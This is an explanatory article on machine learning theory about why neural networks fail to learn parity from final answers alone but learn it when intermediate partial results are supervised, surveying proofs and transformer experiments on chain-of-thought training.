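# When supervising intermediate steps makes a task learnable

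## What it means to learn a task with and without its intermediate steps

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program gets examples that pair an input with the correct output, and must find a rule that also works for new inputs. Many tasks have intermediate steps between the input and the output. Long multiplication involves partial products and carries, and a computer program goes through thousands of internal states before it prints a result. Whoever prepares the training data can include these steps or leave them out. This choice can affect whether a program learns the task at all, as well as how fast. On some tasks, a program fails when it gets only inputs and outputs but learns easily when the data include the steps.

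A learnability separation is a proof or measurement that a learner can master a task with reasonable resources under one kind of supervision but not under another. Each separation holds for a particular kind of learner under stated assumptions, and it may not hold for other learners or under other assumptions.

### What the training data contain

End-to-end training uses only inputs and final answers. Step supervision adds the correct intermediate results as training targets. To do this, someone must first choose a decomposition, meaning a particular list of sub-results to split the task into, and most tasks allow several.

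A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this as a learning problem, in which an unknown function f takes any string of tokens and returns the next one. The process applies f to an input x, appends the result, and repeats with the longer string until it has produced T tokens. The last token is the answer, and the tokens before it are the chain of thought. An end-to-end training example consists of x and the last token, while an example with step supervision consists of x and all T tokens.

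In both cases, the learner is tested on a fresh x with no steps supplied, and only the last token is graded. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) use the same definitions in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*. They compare the two situations to learning mathematics from a master, where one student reads only the polished proofs and another also watches the master try out examples and abandon approaches.

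Models trained on intermediate steps usually learn by teacher forcing, which means they are given the correct earlier steps when they learn each new one. At test time the correct steps aren't available, so the model has to build on what it wrote itself. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) prove in *Sub-task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that the chance of a wrong final answer at test time is at most the sum of the error rates at the single steps under teacher forcing. This is because, on any input where the model gets every step right under teacher forcing, it writes the same correct steps on its own. A model with an error rate of one in a thousand at each of a hundred steps therefore gets at most one answer in ten wrong.

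Reinforcement learning doesn't use targets. The model writes its own steps and answer and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. As in end-to-end training, nobody supplies or checks the steps. But here the model does write steps, and they all receive the same reward, whether they are good or bad.

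### Parity on a hidden subset

Theorists keep returning to one small task. Take a string of bits, each written as +1 or −1, and a subset of the positions that stays the same from one string to the next but that the learner doesn't know. The parity of the subset is the product of its bits: +1 if the subset holds an even number of −1s, and −1 if it holds an odd number. The learner has to predict this product for new strings. (Wies and colleagues write the bits as 0 and 1 and ask whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which is the same task.)

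Let the input be the eight bits (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, +1), and let the hidden subset be positions 2, 3, 5 and 8, which hold −1, −1, −1 and +1. Wies and colleagues use a natural decomposition that multiplies the subset's bits in neighbouring pairs. The partial results are x₂x₃ = +1 and x₅x₈ = −1, and their product is the answer, −1.

| Training | What the learner gets besides the eight bits |
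|---|---|
| End-to-end | −1 |
| Step supervision | +1, then −1, then the answer −1 |
| Outcome reward | No targets. The model writes its own partial results and answer, and scores 1 if the answer is −1 and 0 otherwise |

The table doesn't show that the hidden positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8. The learner has to infer them from many such examples, and the intermediate steps reduce the number of possibilities it has to consider. Suppose it knows that the subset has four members. There are 70 subsets of that size, and the answer −1 on this input rules out exactly half of them. If the learner also has the first partial result, +1, and knows that it is the product of two bits, it can search for that pair first. There are only 28 pairs, and 13 of them are consistent with this example. The difference hardly matters at eight bits, but with 32 bits and a hidden subset of 16, there are 496 pairs and about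 601 million subsets.

The answer takes one of two values, so under outcome reward a model that guesses is rewarded half the time, even if its intermediate steps are wrong. On this input, the tokens −1, +1, −1 earn the full reward although both partial results are wrong.

### Representing, determining and finding a function

When a network fails to learn parity from answers alone, there are several possible explanations, and it is easy to run them together.

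A network may fail to learn a function because it can't represent the function, meaning that no setting of its weights computes it. Parity is hard to learn for a different reason. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer and ten hidden units per input bit. For every subset of the input bits, some setting of the weights computes the parity exactly. But with around 30 input bits, the network still did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

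A task may be hard to learn because the examples don't contain enough information to identify the right function. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. For a finite list of N candidate functions, Joshi and colleagues show that (2/ε)(log N + log(1/δ)) examples are enough to bring the error rate down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ, even when the data contain only answers. The learner only has to return any candidate that fits every example.

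Parity needs even fewer examples. Two different subsets give different answers on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. Thirty bits have 2³⁰ subsets, roughly a billion. After 40 random examples, the expected number of wrong subsets remaining is 2³⁰/2⁴⁰, or about 0.001. Forty examples therefore almost certainly determine the function, yet the network fails to learn it even with far more.

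The remaining obstacle is the search for a solution. A task is computationally hard when the data hold enough information to solve it but nobody knows an efficient algorithm to extract that information, or none can exist under stated assumptions. Whether a task is hard can depend on the algorithm. Deep networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that for parity this direction contains almost no information about which subset is the hidden one. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, finds the subset quickly if the answers contain no mistakes, but nobody uses it to train language models. Parity is also hard only while the subset is unknown. If the designer knows in advance that the subset is, say, the whole string, a suitable recurrent network can learn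 the task.

Wies and colleagues also study functions that are harder to learn. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no algorithm can learn them from answers alone in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.

Without the intermediate steps, a learner may need more examples to determine a function or more computing time to find it. Joshi and colleagues separate these two requirements in their results, which matters because hiding the steps affects them differently. For some families of functions, it raises the number of examples needed. For others, it leaves that number unchanged but makes the search intractable, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Intermediate steps can also affect what a model can represent, since a model that writes intermediate tokens can sometimes compute functions that the same network cannot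 compute in a single pass, but this gap doesn't depend on the training data.

### Where the idea came from

Animal trainers taught tasks in stages before machine learning researchers did. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* recounts how the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two of his students taught a pigeon to bowl in 1943. Skinner called the technique shaping, a term that first appeared in print in 1951, in an article that explains how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer rewards the dog whenever its head rises above some line on the wall, and moves the line up once the dog does this often. *Flexible shaping* (Krueger and Dayan, 2009) describes the teacher as splitting a complete task into sub-components. But Skinner's dog is rewarded for easier versions of the trick and gets no labels for its parts. Shaping is therefore at least as much an ancestor of the curriculum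 as of step supervision. A curriculum is training data ordered or mixed so that easier instances help the learner with harder ones.

In *Knowledge Matters*, Gülçehre and Bengio (2016) tested intermediate targets on neural networks. Each image held three simple shapes, rotated and scaled at random, and the task was to tell whether all three were of the same kind. The network had a lower part that processed the image patch by patch and an upper part that combined the results. They first trained the lower part to name the shape, if any, in each patch. With 80,000 training images, the finished network got 0.01% of test images wrong. When trained only on the yes-or-no answer, the same design got 12.4% wrong and a larger one got 6.7% wrong. Most standard methods stayed near 50% error, which is chance level.

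The contrast had looked starker three years earlier, when Gülçehre and Bengio (2013), in the first version of *Knowledge Matters*, reported every other method at chance. The contrast also depends on the amount of data. With 20,000 images, even the network with intermediate targets got 30.7% wrong. The targets also add a lot of information, since each image comes with 64 patch labels as well as a single yes or no. But a shortage of images can't fully explain the difference. One variant without intermediate targets still had 50.1% error after a stream of 1.58 million fresh images, while another reached 27.5% after about a million. Gülçehre and Bengio suspected that training stalls at certain points even though much better solutions exist. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, working on different tasks, later attributed the difficulty to gradients that contain too little information about the target.

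Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), who work on self-driving cars at Mobileye, compare how many examples are needed to check two kinds of driving system in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. An end-to-end system maps camera and radar signals straight to steering and speed, whereas a decomposed one has separate modules for tasks such as detecting vehicles and finding lanes. Telling whether a system fails with probability ε or 2ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because a much smaller sample will probably contain no failures. Suppose an accident requires three nearly independent failures at once, each with a probability of about one in a million. The chance of all three is then about 10⁻¹⁸. Tens of millions of examples can establish the three separate rates, while checking the whole system end to end would take about 10¹⁸.

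The entire saving depends on the components failing nearly independently, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume in advance. A dataset just large enough to check each component is too small to check that assumption, because joint failures are far too rare to appear in it. The calculation also only concerns validating an existing system. As Wies and colleagues point out, it does not give an example of a task where the intermediate steps make training feasible.

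### The question for reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers now train them largely by having a program check whether the final answer is right, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The leading companies publish little about their training recipes, so outsiders can't say exactly how large a share of training this method makes up. Still, these models seem to be in much the same position as the end-to-end learner on parity, and one might expect them to get stuck too.

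Reinforcement learning starts from a base model that has already trained on an enormous body of text, including worked solutions, whereas the network that fails on parity starts from random weights and has no hint of where the hidden subset lies. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that learns from an outcome check to carry out long step-by-step computations. Applied directly, reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already has a fair chance of solving full-length problems, and that chance can shrink exponentially as the problems grow. A model that gets each step right nine times in ten, independently, completes a fifty-step chain without error about once in 200 attempts, and a hundred-step chain about once in 38,000. Whether the gaps between learning from answers and learning from steps also apply to reasoning models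 therefore depends on how much of the steps the base model has already learned.

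## Why gradient training fails on parity from answers alone

Gradient descent fails on parity because each weight update depends on an average over examples, and this average is almost the same whichever subset of bits determines the answer.

### Different parities are uncorrelated

Multiplying the parities of two different subsets gives the parity of the bits that belong to only one of them. A bit in both subsets appears twice in the product and drops out, since (+1)² and (−1)² both equal 1. For the subsets {2, 3, 5, 8} and {2, 3, 5, 7}, the product is x₇x₈. If every bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, x₇x₈ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages to zero. The product averages to zero for any two different subsets, because at least one bit always remains.

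The average of the product is the correlation between the two parities. When it is zero, a guess gets no credit for being nearly right. A learner that has found three of the four positions and got the last one wrong agrees with the target on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a learner that has found none of them.

### How much the gradient depends on the target

Suppose the network computes f(x), the target parity is h(x), and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all inputs. The derivative of this loss with respect to one weight is

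E[f(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)],

where E stands for the average over inputs and g(x) is the rate at which the output f(x) changes with that weight. The first term doesn't involve the target. The target enters only through the second term, which is the correlation between h and g.

No function can correlate strongly with many uncorrelated functions at once. One can picture the parities as perpendicular axes in a space with a great many dimensions, and g as an arrow in that space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared components of the arrow along the axes add up to at most its squared length. If there are N candidate parities, the squared correlation between g and a parity is therefore, on average over the candidates, at most E[g²]/N. Adding this up over all the weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

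Var ≤ G²/N.

Var, the variance of the gradient over targets, is the average squared distance between one target's gradient and the mean gradient for all N targets. G² is an upper bound on E[g²] summed over the weights, so G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights.

| Input bits | Subset size | Candidates N | Typical distance from the mean gradient, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
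| 8 | 4 | 70 | G/8 |
| 30 | 3 | 4,060 | G/64 |
| 32 | 16 | 601,080,390 | G/24,500 |
| 64 | 32 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | G/1,350,000,000 |

The bound also limits how many subsets can produce a gradient far from the mean, because the squared distances from the mean sum to at most G² over all N candidates. Suppose G is 1 and the subset contains 16 of 32 bits. At any given setting of the weights, at most 10,000 of the 601,080,390 candidates can produce a gradient more than 0.01 from the mean, because 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. All the others produce nearly the same gradient. With a subset of 32 out of 64 bits, there are three billion times as many candidates, but the limit is still 10,000.

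The network's design affects the bound only through G, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help unless its output becomes enormously sensitive to its weights.

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the sampling error for a batch of m examples is roughly G/√m. Detecting a signal of size G/24,500 in a single step would take a batch of about 600 million examples. But a weak signal can add up over many steps if its direction stays consistent, so this estimate alone doesn't prove that training fails.

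### The gradient oracle

Proofs that gradient training fails replace the training data with an oracle. The learner submits a setting of the weights and gets back a vector within ε of the true gradient. The learner never sees an example, and the oracle may choose the errors that help the learner least.

Kim and Suzuki (2024) build such an oracle in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. It returns the mean gradient over all candidate targets if the true gradient lies within ε of that mean, and the true gradient otherwise. (Their appendix swaps these two cases, but the proof only works in the order given here.) As long as the learner keeps getting the mean, it ends up with the same weights for almost every target. A single setting of the weights can't predict hundreds of millions of uncorrelated parities, so for nearly all of them the learner does no better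 than chance.

With ε = 0.01 and G = 1, each query can rule out at most 10,000 candidate subsets. Checking every 16-bit subset of 32 bits would take at least 60,000 queries, which is feasible, but checking every 32-bit subset of 64 bits would take more than 180 trillion.

The argument comes from the statistical-query model, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. A learner in this model can ask for the average of any function of an example and its label, and gets an answer correct to within some tolerance. A gradient is a set of such averages, one for each weight. Kearns proved that every such learner needs a number of queries exponential in the number of bits for at least one parity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the general reason, which is that a query with tolerance τ can noticeably test only about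 1/τ² parities, the count of 10,000 above.

The proofs' weakness is that they assume an adversary chooses the errors to hide the target, which real rounding does not do. The errors can at least be very small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow them to be much smaller than machine precision. Wies and colleagues need an error of order e^(−d/3) for d input bits, or roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 64 bits, ignoring constants. They state their theorem for any approximation of that accuracy, but Kim and Suzuki point out that it holds only for certain adversarial errors.

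### Finite training sets

The earlier bound applies to a gradient averaged over all possible inputs, but a real training set holds n examples. On a finite sample, two different parities rarely agree on exactly half the examples. Their correlation is typically around 1/√n, so the axes in the picture are no longer exactly perpendicular, and with hundreds of millions of them the small overlaps add up. Kim and Suzuki show that the variance of the gradient is then at most 2G² times the larger of 1/N and √(4d/n), where G now bounds the sensitivity at every input. With 32 bits, a subset of 16 and a million examples, the new bound is 0.023 G², more than 13 million times the earlier one.

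Their Theorem 2 turns this into two statements about subsets whose size grows in proportion to d:

- If the number of examples is exponential in d, there is an oracle with exponentially small error such that no learner making polynomially many queries gets its mean squared error below 1 by more than an exponentially small amount. A model that outputs 0 for every input already has an error of exactly 1.
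- If the number of examples is only polynomial in d, the guarantee is polynomial too. Suppose that the model's gradients grow no faster than dᵃ, the oracle's error is of order d⁻ᵇ, and the learner makes at most about dᶜ queries. Then the mean squared error stays above 1 − O(d⁻ʳ), provided that the number of examples is at least of order d^(4a+4b+2c+2r+1).

The exponent in the second part exceeds 11 for the transformer that Kim and Suzuki later train successfully with partial results as targets, which has a = ½ and b slightly above 2. At 64 bits, 64¹¹ is about 7 × 10¹⁹ examples, far more than any training set contains. Even then, the theorem rules out only learners that make few queries.

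The theorem gets stronger as the training set grows. On a small sample, the gradient varies with the target because the examples' labels do. A network might use that variation only to memorize the sample, so the weaker guarantee for small samples doesn't mean that parity is easy to learn from them.

Training also fails in experiments well outside the range that the theorem covers. Kim and Suzuki trained a one-layer transformer by full-batch gradient descent on 100,000 examples of 64 bits with a hidden subset of 32. Without partial results as targets, the loss stopped improving almost immediately, and the model's output settled near 0 for every input. Using several layers didn't help. Wies and colleagues trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018, on answers alone, and it hadn't learned the 32-bit task after more than two million steps.

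### Gaussian elimination and label noise

The oracle results cover learners that see only averages. A learner that can handle examples one at a time has a much easier job.

Write each bit as 0 or 1, and let s₁, s₂, s₃ be unknowns that equal 1 for positions in the hidden subset and 0 elsewhere. Each example is then a linear equation modulo 2, meaning that 1 + 1 = 0. Three examples might give:

- input 110, label 1: s₁ + s₂ = 1
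- input 011, label 1: s₂ + s₃ = 1
- input 111, label 0: s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first and third equations cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is {1, 3}. This is Gaussian elimination, which needs on the order of d examples and d³ operations (d³ is 32,768 for 32 bits). It works by combining particular examples so that the unknowns cancel, which no average over examples does. This is why Kim and Suzuki have to assume that their model processes each example separately.

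Gaussian elimination breaks down when some labels are wrong. Suppose each label is flipped with probability 0.1. At 32 bits, elimination needs to sum about 16 equations to solve for one unknown, and that sum has the correct right-hand side only 51.4% of the time. One workaround is to keep drawing 32 fresh examples until all the labels are right, which takes about 29 attempts. At 500 bits, the chance that 500 labels are all right is about 10⁻²³.

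No efficient method is known for learning large noisy parities, even though the examples contain enough information to identify the subset. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman studied the problem in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, and theorists now build on the assumption that it is hard. For example, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random hidden subset with constant probability once d is large enough. This assumption is unproven, but it covers every efficient algorithm, whereas the noise-free results cover only particular ones.

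### Networks that run another algorithm

The argument also doesn't rule out learning parity by gradient training on one example at a time. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that a network trained by stochastic gradient descent with a batch size of one can learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, including noise-free parity. The network needs specially constructed starting weights, which don't depend on the target. These weights make the training updates carry out the steps of the other algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. The construction tolerates some random noise in the gradients.

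Large batches take this ability away. Abbe and Sandon show that if one adds random noise of size σ to the gradients, the error rate on new inputs is at least

½ − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here m is the batch size, J is the total movement the gradients would cause if the labels were random, and C is the average squared correlation between two randomly drawn targets. For parity, C is 1/N, because two different parities are uncorrelated. When m and N are both very large, the second term nearly vanishes and the error rate stays near one half. When m is 1, the bracket is at least 1 and the bound no longer rules out learning. The result assumes ordinary random noise, not noise chosen by an adversary.

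Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no obvious practical reason to run an algorithm in this roundabout way. But their theorem means that any proof that gradient training fails on parity has to exclude such starting weights, rely on large batches, or restrict the learner in some other way. Wies and colleagues accordingly note that their negative result holds for full gradient descent but not for stochastic gradient descent.

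### Small hidden subsets

The variance bound depends on the number of candidate subsets, so it is much weaker when the learner knows that the hidden subset is small. Thirty bits have only 4,060 subsets of size three, so the gradient can differ from the mean by as much as G/64.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on such sparse parities, with 10, 20 or 30 input bits and subsets of two to four. They tried 15 configurations, most of them small networks with one hidden layer or a single neuron, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 and several kinds of random starting weights. In every combination of these settings, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as the input length d raised to a power proportional to the subset size k. This is close to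 the lower limit for statistical-query learners, which is of order dᵏ queries. Doubling the input length multiplies dᵏ by 8 when k is 3, and by 65,536 when k is 16.

For most of the training the error barely moved from 50%, and then it dropped suddenly. An analysis by Barak and colleagues shows that the gradient is already slightly different for the weights attached to the relevant bits at the start of training, and each step enlarges that difference long before the error rate drops. If the network had been guessing subsets at random until it hit the right one, some runs would have succeeded early by luck, but they saw no early successes in a million runs.

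These experiments used small instances, and the scaling got worse on larger ones. Gaussian elimination solves any noise-free parity, so the results don't show that sparse parities are hard in principle. With noise, the long running time appears unavoidable. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) states the standard conjecture that, even with unlimited examples, no algorithm can detect a noisy sparse parity in time d raised to a power that grows more slowly than k.

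### One fixed parity

The variance argument is about an average over targets, so a particular parity, such as the full parity (the product of all the input bits), could be an exception. In practice, standard gradient training fails on the full parity too, once the input is moderately long. No theorem can show that a single fixed function is hard for every learner, because a program that returns that function would count as having learned it. A proof that the full parity is hard to learn therefore has to be about a specific kind of network and training procedure.

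Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a hardness result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights start as random Gaussian numbers, and training adds fresh Gaussian noise to them at each step. For any fixed parity of k input bits, the loss stays within e^(−k/18) of the loss of a network that always outputs zero, unless the width, the number of steps or some other parameter is exponential in k.

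The proof concerns a single hidden unit. The gradient for its weights depends on the correlation between the parity and whether the unit is active. Averaged over random Gaussian weights, the square of this correlation is less than 6e^(−k/4), or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for a subset of k = 100 bits. The added noise is much larger than the resulting gradient, so the weights follow a random walk. Some settings of the weights have large gradients, but a random walk is very unlikely to reach them.

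This removes both the adversary and the average over targets, but the theorem uses a linear loss, which rewards correlation with the target. For the more common squared error, Shoshani and Shamir prove a similar result only for a single unit. The theorem's constants are also large. With unit-sized starting weights and noise, d + 1 hidden units and a thousand steps, its conditions require a subset of about 1,700 bits, while the network of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues already failed at around 30.

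The starting weights matter as well. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows that stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network perfectly learns parities over all but a constant number of the bits if each weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. With Gaussian starting weights, gradient descent with limited precision can't learn them. A calculation by Shoshani and Shamir suggests why. When all of a unit's weights have the same magnitude, its activity can have a correlation of order 1/√k with the full parity, which is large enough for training to pick up.

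More recent work extends the negative results to more kinds of models. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that any family of models that can express all parities, including ReLU networks whose width is proportional to the input length, has some target that gradient descent can't learn in polynomially many steps. For simplicity, the proof covers only full-batch gradient descent. Shoshani and Shamir also leave open the stochastic version, which developers use in practice, but they conjecture that parity is hard for it too, across an extremely broad class of networks.

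## Parity with partial results as training targets

When the training data include partial results, a network can find the hidden bits two at a time, because each partial result produces a gradient that depends detectably on the correct pair of bits. Both recurrent networks and transformers can then learn the task.

### A tree of two-bit products

Wies and colleagues use a task whose answer is the product of the bits in a hidden subset containing half the input. Their decomposition multiplies neighbouring pairs of bits in the subset, then neighbouring products, until only the answer remains. With 32 input bits and a subset of 16, this gives eight products, then four, two and one. These 15 labels form a binary tree with the answer at the top. A training sequence consists of the 32 bits followed by the labels, level by level.

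Every label is the product of exactly two earlier tokens. The first label follows 32 tokens, which form 496 pairs, and the last follows 46 tokens (the input and 14 partial results), which form 1,035 pairs. A learner that knows this, but not which pairs are right, can check every pair for every label with 11,255 tests. Without the labels, there are 601 million subsets to check.

The labels reduce the number of examples needed much less than the number of tests. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong pairs, so after 24 examples the expected number of wrong pairs left across all 15 labels is about 0.0007. With answers alone, about 40 examples bring the expected number of wrong subsets that low, so the partial results make little difference to a learner with unlimited computing time.

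Gradient descent doesn't test pairs one by one, but the number of candidates still affects it. The variance bound rises from G/24,500 for a subset of 16 unknown bits to G/22 for the first label, which has 496 candidate pairs. The bound is only an upper limit, so a useful gradient is possible but not guaranteed.

### The theorem for recurrent networks

Wies and colleagues prove that training succeeds for the Elman network, a simple recurrent network from 1990. The network reads one token at a time and updates a list of numbers, the hidden state, using the previous state and the new token. Training changes only the weights that connect one hidden state to the next, and all other weights stay at their random starting values. Training uses teacher forcing, and the loss includes only the partial results and the answer.

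The proof extends an earlier guarantee for such networks, which covers functions that depend on few positions and that a low-degree polynomial can compute. A two-bit parity meets both conditions. If the bits are 0 or 1 and s is their sum, the label is +1, −1 or +1 when s is 0, 1 or 2, and the polynomial 2s² − 4s + 1 takes these values. The polynomial in the paper's appendix contains an arithmetic slip, but a correct one also satisfies the paper's conditions. The parity of the whole subset depends on d/2 positions, and the resources the guarantee requires grow exponentially with the number of positions.

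Training on partial results therefore brings the error rate below ε in a number of updates polynomial in d and 1/ε. The main proof uses stochastic gradient descent, but the hardness result for training on answers alone holds only for full gradient descent. Wies and colleagues extend the positive result to full gradient descent with limited precision so that both results cover the same network and training method.

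The theorem's polynomial bound on the number of updates grows with the square of a complexity measure. The main text puts this measure at order d, but the formula in the appendix gives T²⁴ for two-bit parities, where T is the length of the sequence the network reads. With 8 input bits, T is 10, and the bound is around 10⁴⁸ updates even without its constants. The theorem shows that the number of updates doesn't grow exponentially, but it can't be used to predict how long training takes.

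### Errors across steps

The bound for teacher forcing gives at most 15% wrong answers at test time when the error rate is 1% at each of 15 steps. For parity, the actual rate should be close to this bound, because one wrong partial result flips the sign of every product above it in the tree. Suppose the network makes an independent error at 1% of the steps and otherwise correctly multiplies whatever it has written. The answer is wrong whenever the number of errors is odd, which happens 13% of the time. With 256 input bits there are 127 steps, and the same error rate per step gives 46% wrong answers, hardly better than guessing. The steps must become more accurate as the chain gets longer, but the total computation stays polynomial because the number of steps grows only in proportion to d.

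### A transformer on 8 to 256 bits

Wies and colleagues also trained their 12-layer, BERT-sized transformer on the partial results. They used batches of 32 examples, three random subsets for each input length, and the best of several learning rates and other settings. During testing, the model wrote its own partial results. The researchers counted a task as learned once accuracy on held-out examples passed 60%; it usually rose above 95% soon afterwards.

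| Input bits | Updates with partial results | Updates with answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 185 |
| 16 | 333 | 212,000 |
| 32 | 1,480 | Not learned after more than 2 million |
| 64 | 11,000 | Not learned after 100,000 |
| 128 | 58,000 | Not learned after 100,000 |
| 256 | 720,000 | Not learned after 100,000 |

When trained on partial results, the model needed between 4 and 12 times as many updates each time the input length doubled. When trained on answers alone, it needed about seven times as many for every two bits added from 14 upwards. At 18 bits it needed 1.5 million updates, or 49 million examples, although only 262,144 different inputs of that length exist.

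The comparison is most informative at 32 bits and below, because the runs on answers alone at 64 bits and above stopped after 100,000 updates. At that point, the model trained with partial results was also still at chance on 256 bits, and it learned the task only with further training.

### Why the right pair stands out

Kim and Suzuki use the same tree with a one-layer transformer that is simple enough to calculate its first gradient by hand. To produce a label, the model takes a weighted average of all earlier tokens and applies a fixed function φ, with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. Two equal bits average to +1 or −1 and have product +1, while two different bits average to 0 and have product −1. The model therefore gets the right product if it gives weight ½ to each of the two correct tokens and none to the others. It only has to learn these weights, which come from a table of scores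 with one entry for each pair of label and earlier position.

At the start all scores are zero, so every earlier token gets the same weight. Number the tokens from the start of the sequence, so that label m has m − 1 tokens before it, and let z be their average. The part of the gradient that favours some positions j over others is

−(2c/(m − 1)) · mean of (x_m · z · x_j),

where the mean is over the training examples and c is a positive constant that depends on the shape of φ near 0. Since z is an average of earlier tokens, the mean splits up into terms of the form x_m · x_a · x_j, one for each earlier token a, each divided by m − 1. If a and j are the correct pair, their product equals the label x_m, so x_m · x_a · x_j is +1 in every example. For any other choice, at least one hidden or irrelevant bit is left over, and the product averages to about zero.

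Each of the two correct positions therefore gets a gradient of −2c/(m − 1)², which is of order d⁻² because m lies between d and 2d. The other positions get only sampling noise. With 64 input bits and 100,000 examples, the mean of x_m · z · x_j for the first label is 1/64, or about 0.016, at a correct position, and typically around 0.0004 in size at a wrong one. If the label were the parity of 32 hidden bits, multiplying it by any two input bits would leave a product of at least 30 bits, so no position would stand out.

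### One update with teacher forcing

The noise shrinks as the number of examples n grows, and slightly more than d² examples are enough to keep it below the signal. This leads to Kim and Suzuki's Theorem 5, which assumes that n is of order d^(2+ε) for some ε > 0, that the data supply the correct earlier steps, and that each gradient contains an error of order at most d^(−2−ε/8). Under these assumptions, for any hidden subset, a single update with a suitably large learning rate brings the largest error on test answers down to order d^(−ε/8), with high probability once d is large enough.

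The large step raises the scores of the two correct positions well above the rest. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so each correct position ends up with about half the weight. Every label has its own row of scores, so the model learns all levels of the tree in the same update. The theorem holds even when an adversary chooses the gradient errors, as one does in the hardness proof for training on answers alone.

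Theorem 5 guarantees little unless the input is very long. With ε = 1 and 64 bits, the factor d^(−ε/8) in its bound is 0.59, and this is multiplied by an unspecified constant. The proven gap between training with partial results and training on answers alone is also narrow when the number of examples is polynomial. With d^(11+ε) examples, Kim and Suzuki show only that training on answers alone needs more than about d^(ε/4) gradient queries, while training with partial results needs one.

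The model's outputs lie between −1 and +1, so a partial result can have the right sign but still be slightly off. These small errors could build up along the chain, but φ is flat at 0 and ±1, which suppresses them. With the φ used in the experiments and the weights on the correct pair, an error of e in the average becomes an error of 4e² in the output. An error of 0.1 becomes 0.04 at the next level, and then at most 0.0064. Errors above 0.25 grow instead, from 0.3 to 0.36 and then up to 0.52, so the model has to be reasonably accurate before the suppression works.

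### Training on the model's own steps

With teacher forcing, the model never trains on its own partial results. If it had to write the whole chain during training, its weighted averages would all start close to 0, and φ would turn them into values close to −1 whatever the input. The model would then have to predict the higher labels from partial results that contain no information. Because the higher outputs depend on the lower ones, the errors in these predictions would also feed back into the gradients for the lower levels, where they could swamp the signal from the correct pairs.

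Kim and Suzuki change three things to prevent this:

- A label can draw only on tokens from lower levels of the tree. Errors then pass through log₂ k levels for a subset of k bits, which is five levels for 32 bits, and not through all 31 steps in a row.
- The model also processes a set of random bit strings that have no labels. If any partial result on one level comes out close to −1 for every one of these strings, the model can't have learned it yet, since a real parity would be +1 for about half of them. A filter then sets the outputs on the next level to zero, and those outputs contribute nothing to the gradient.
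- After each update, the training procedure rounds every score to the nearest whole number, which removes small unwanted changes.

Under these conditions, the model learns one level per update. Theorem 7 guarantees that log₂ k updates are enough, again with slightly more than d² examples, and that the largest error on test answers after those updates shrinks faster than any inverse power of d as d grows.

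Theorem 7 drops teacher forcing, so the model builds on its own earlier steps, but the loss still compares every step with its correct label. The random strings don't replace these labels, because the filter detects only a partial result that never changes. A model that multiplied the wrong pair of bits would pass the filter, and only the labels would reveal the mistake. The theorem is therefore no evidence that a model can learn parity from the final answer by checking its own reasoning.

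Kim and Suzuki's failed run on answers alone was part of a comparison of four training methods, with subsets of 8, 16 and 32 out of 64 bits. With the 32-bit subset, each method ran for 350 full-batch updates.

| Training | Labels in the loss | Earlier steps during training | Subsets learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answer only | The model's own | None |
| Plain chain of thought | Every step | The model's own | 8 bits |
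| Teacher forcing | Every step | Correct ones from the data | 8, 16 and 32 bits |
| Self-consistency check | Every step | The model's own, with unready levels switched off | 8, 16 and 32 bits |

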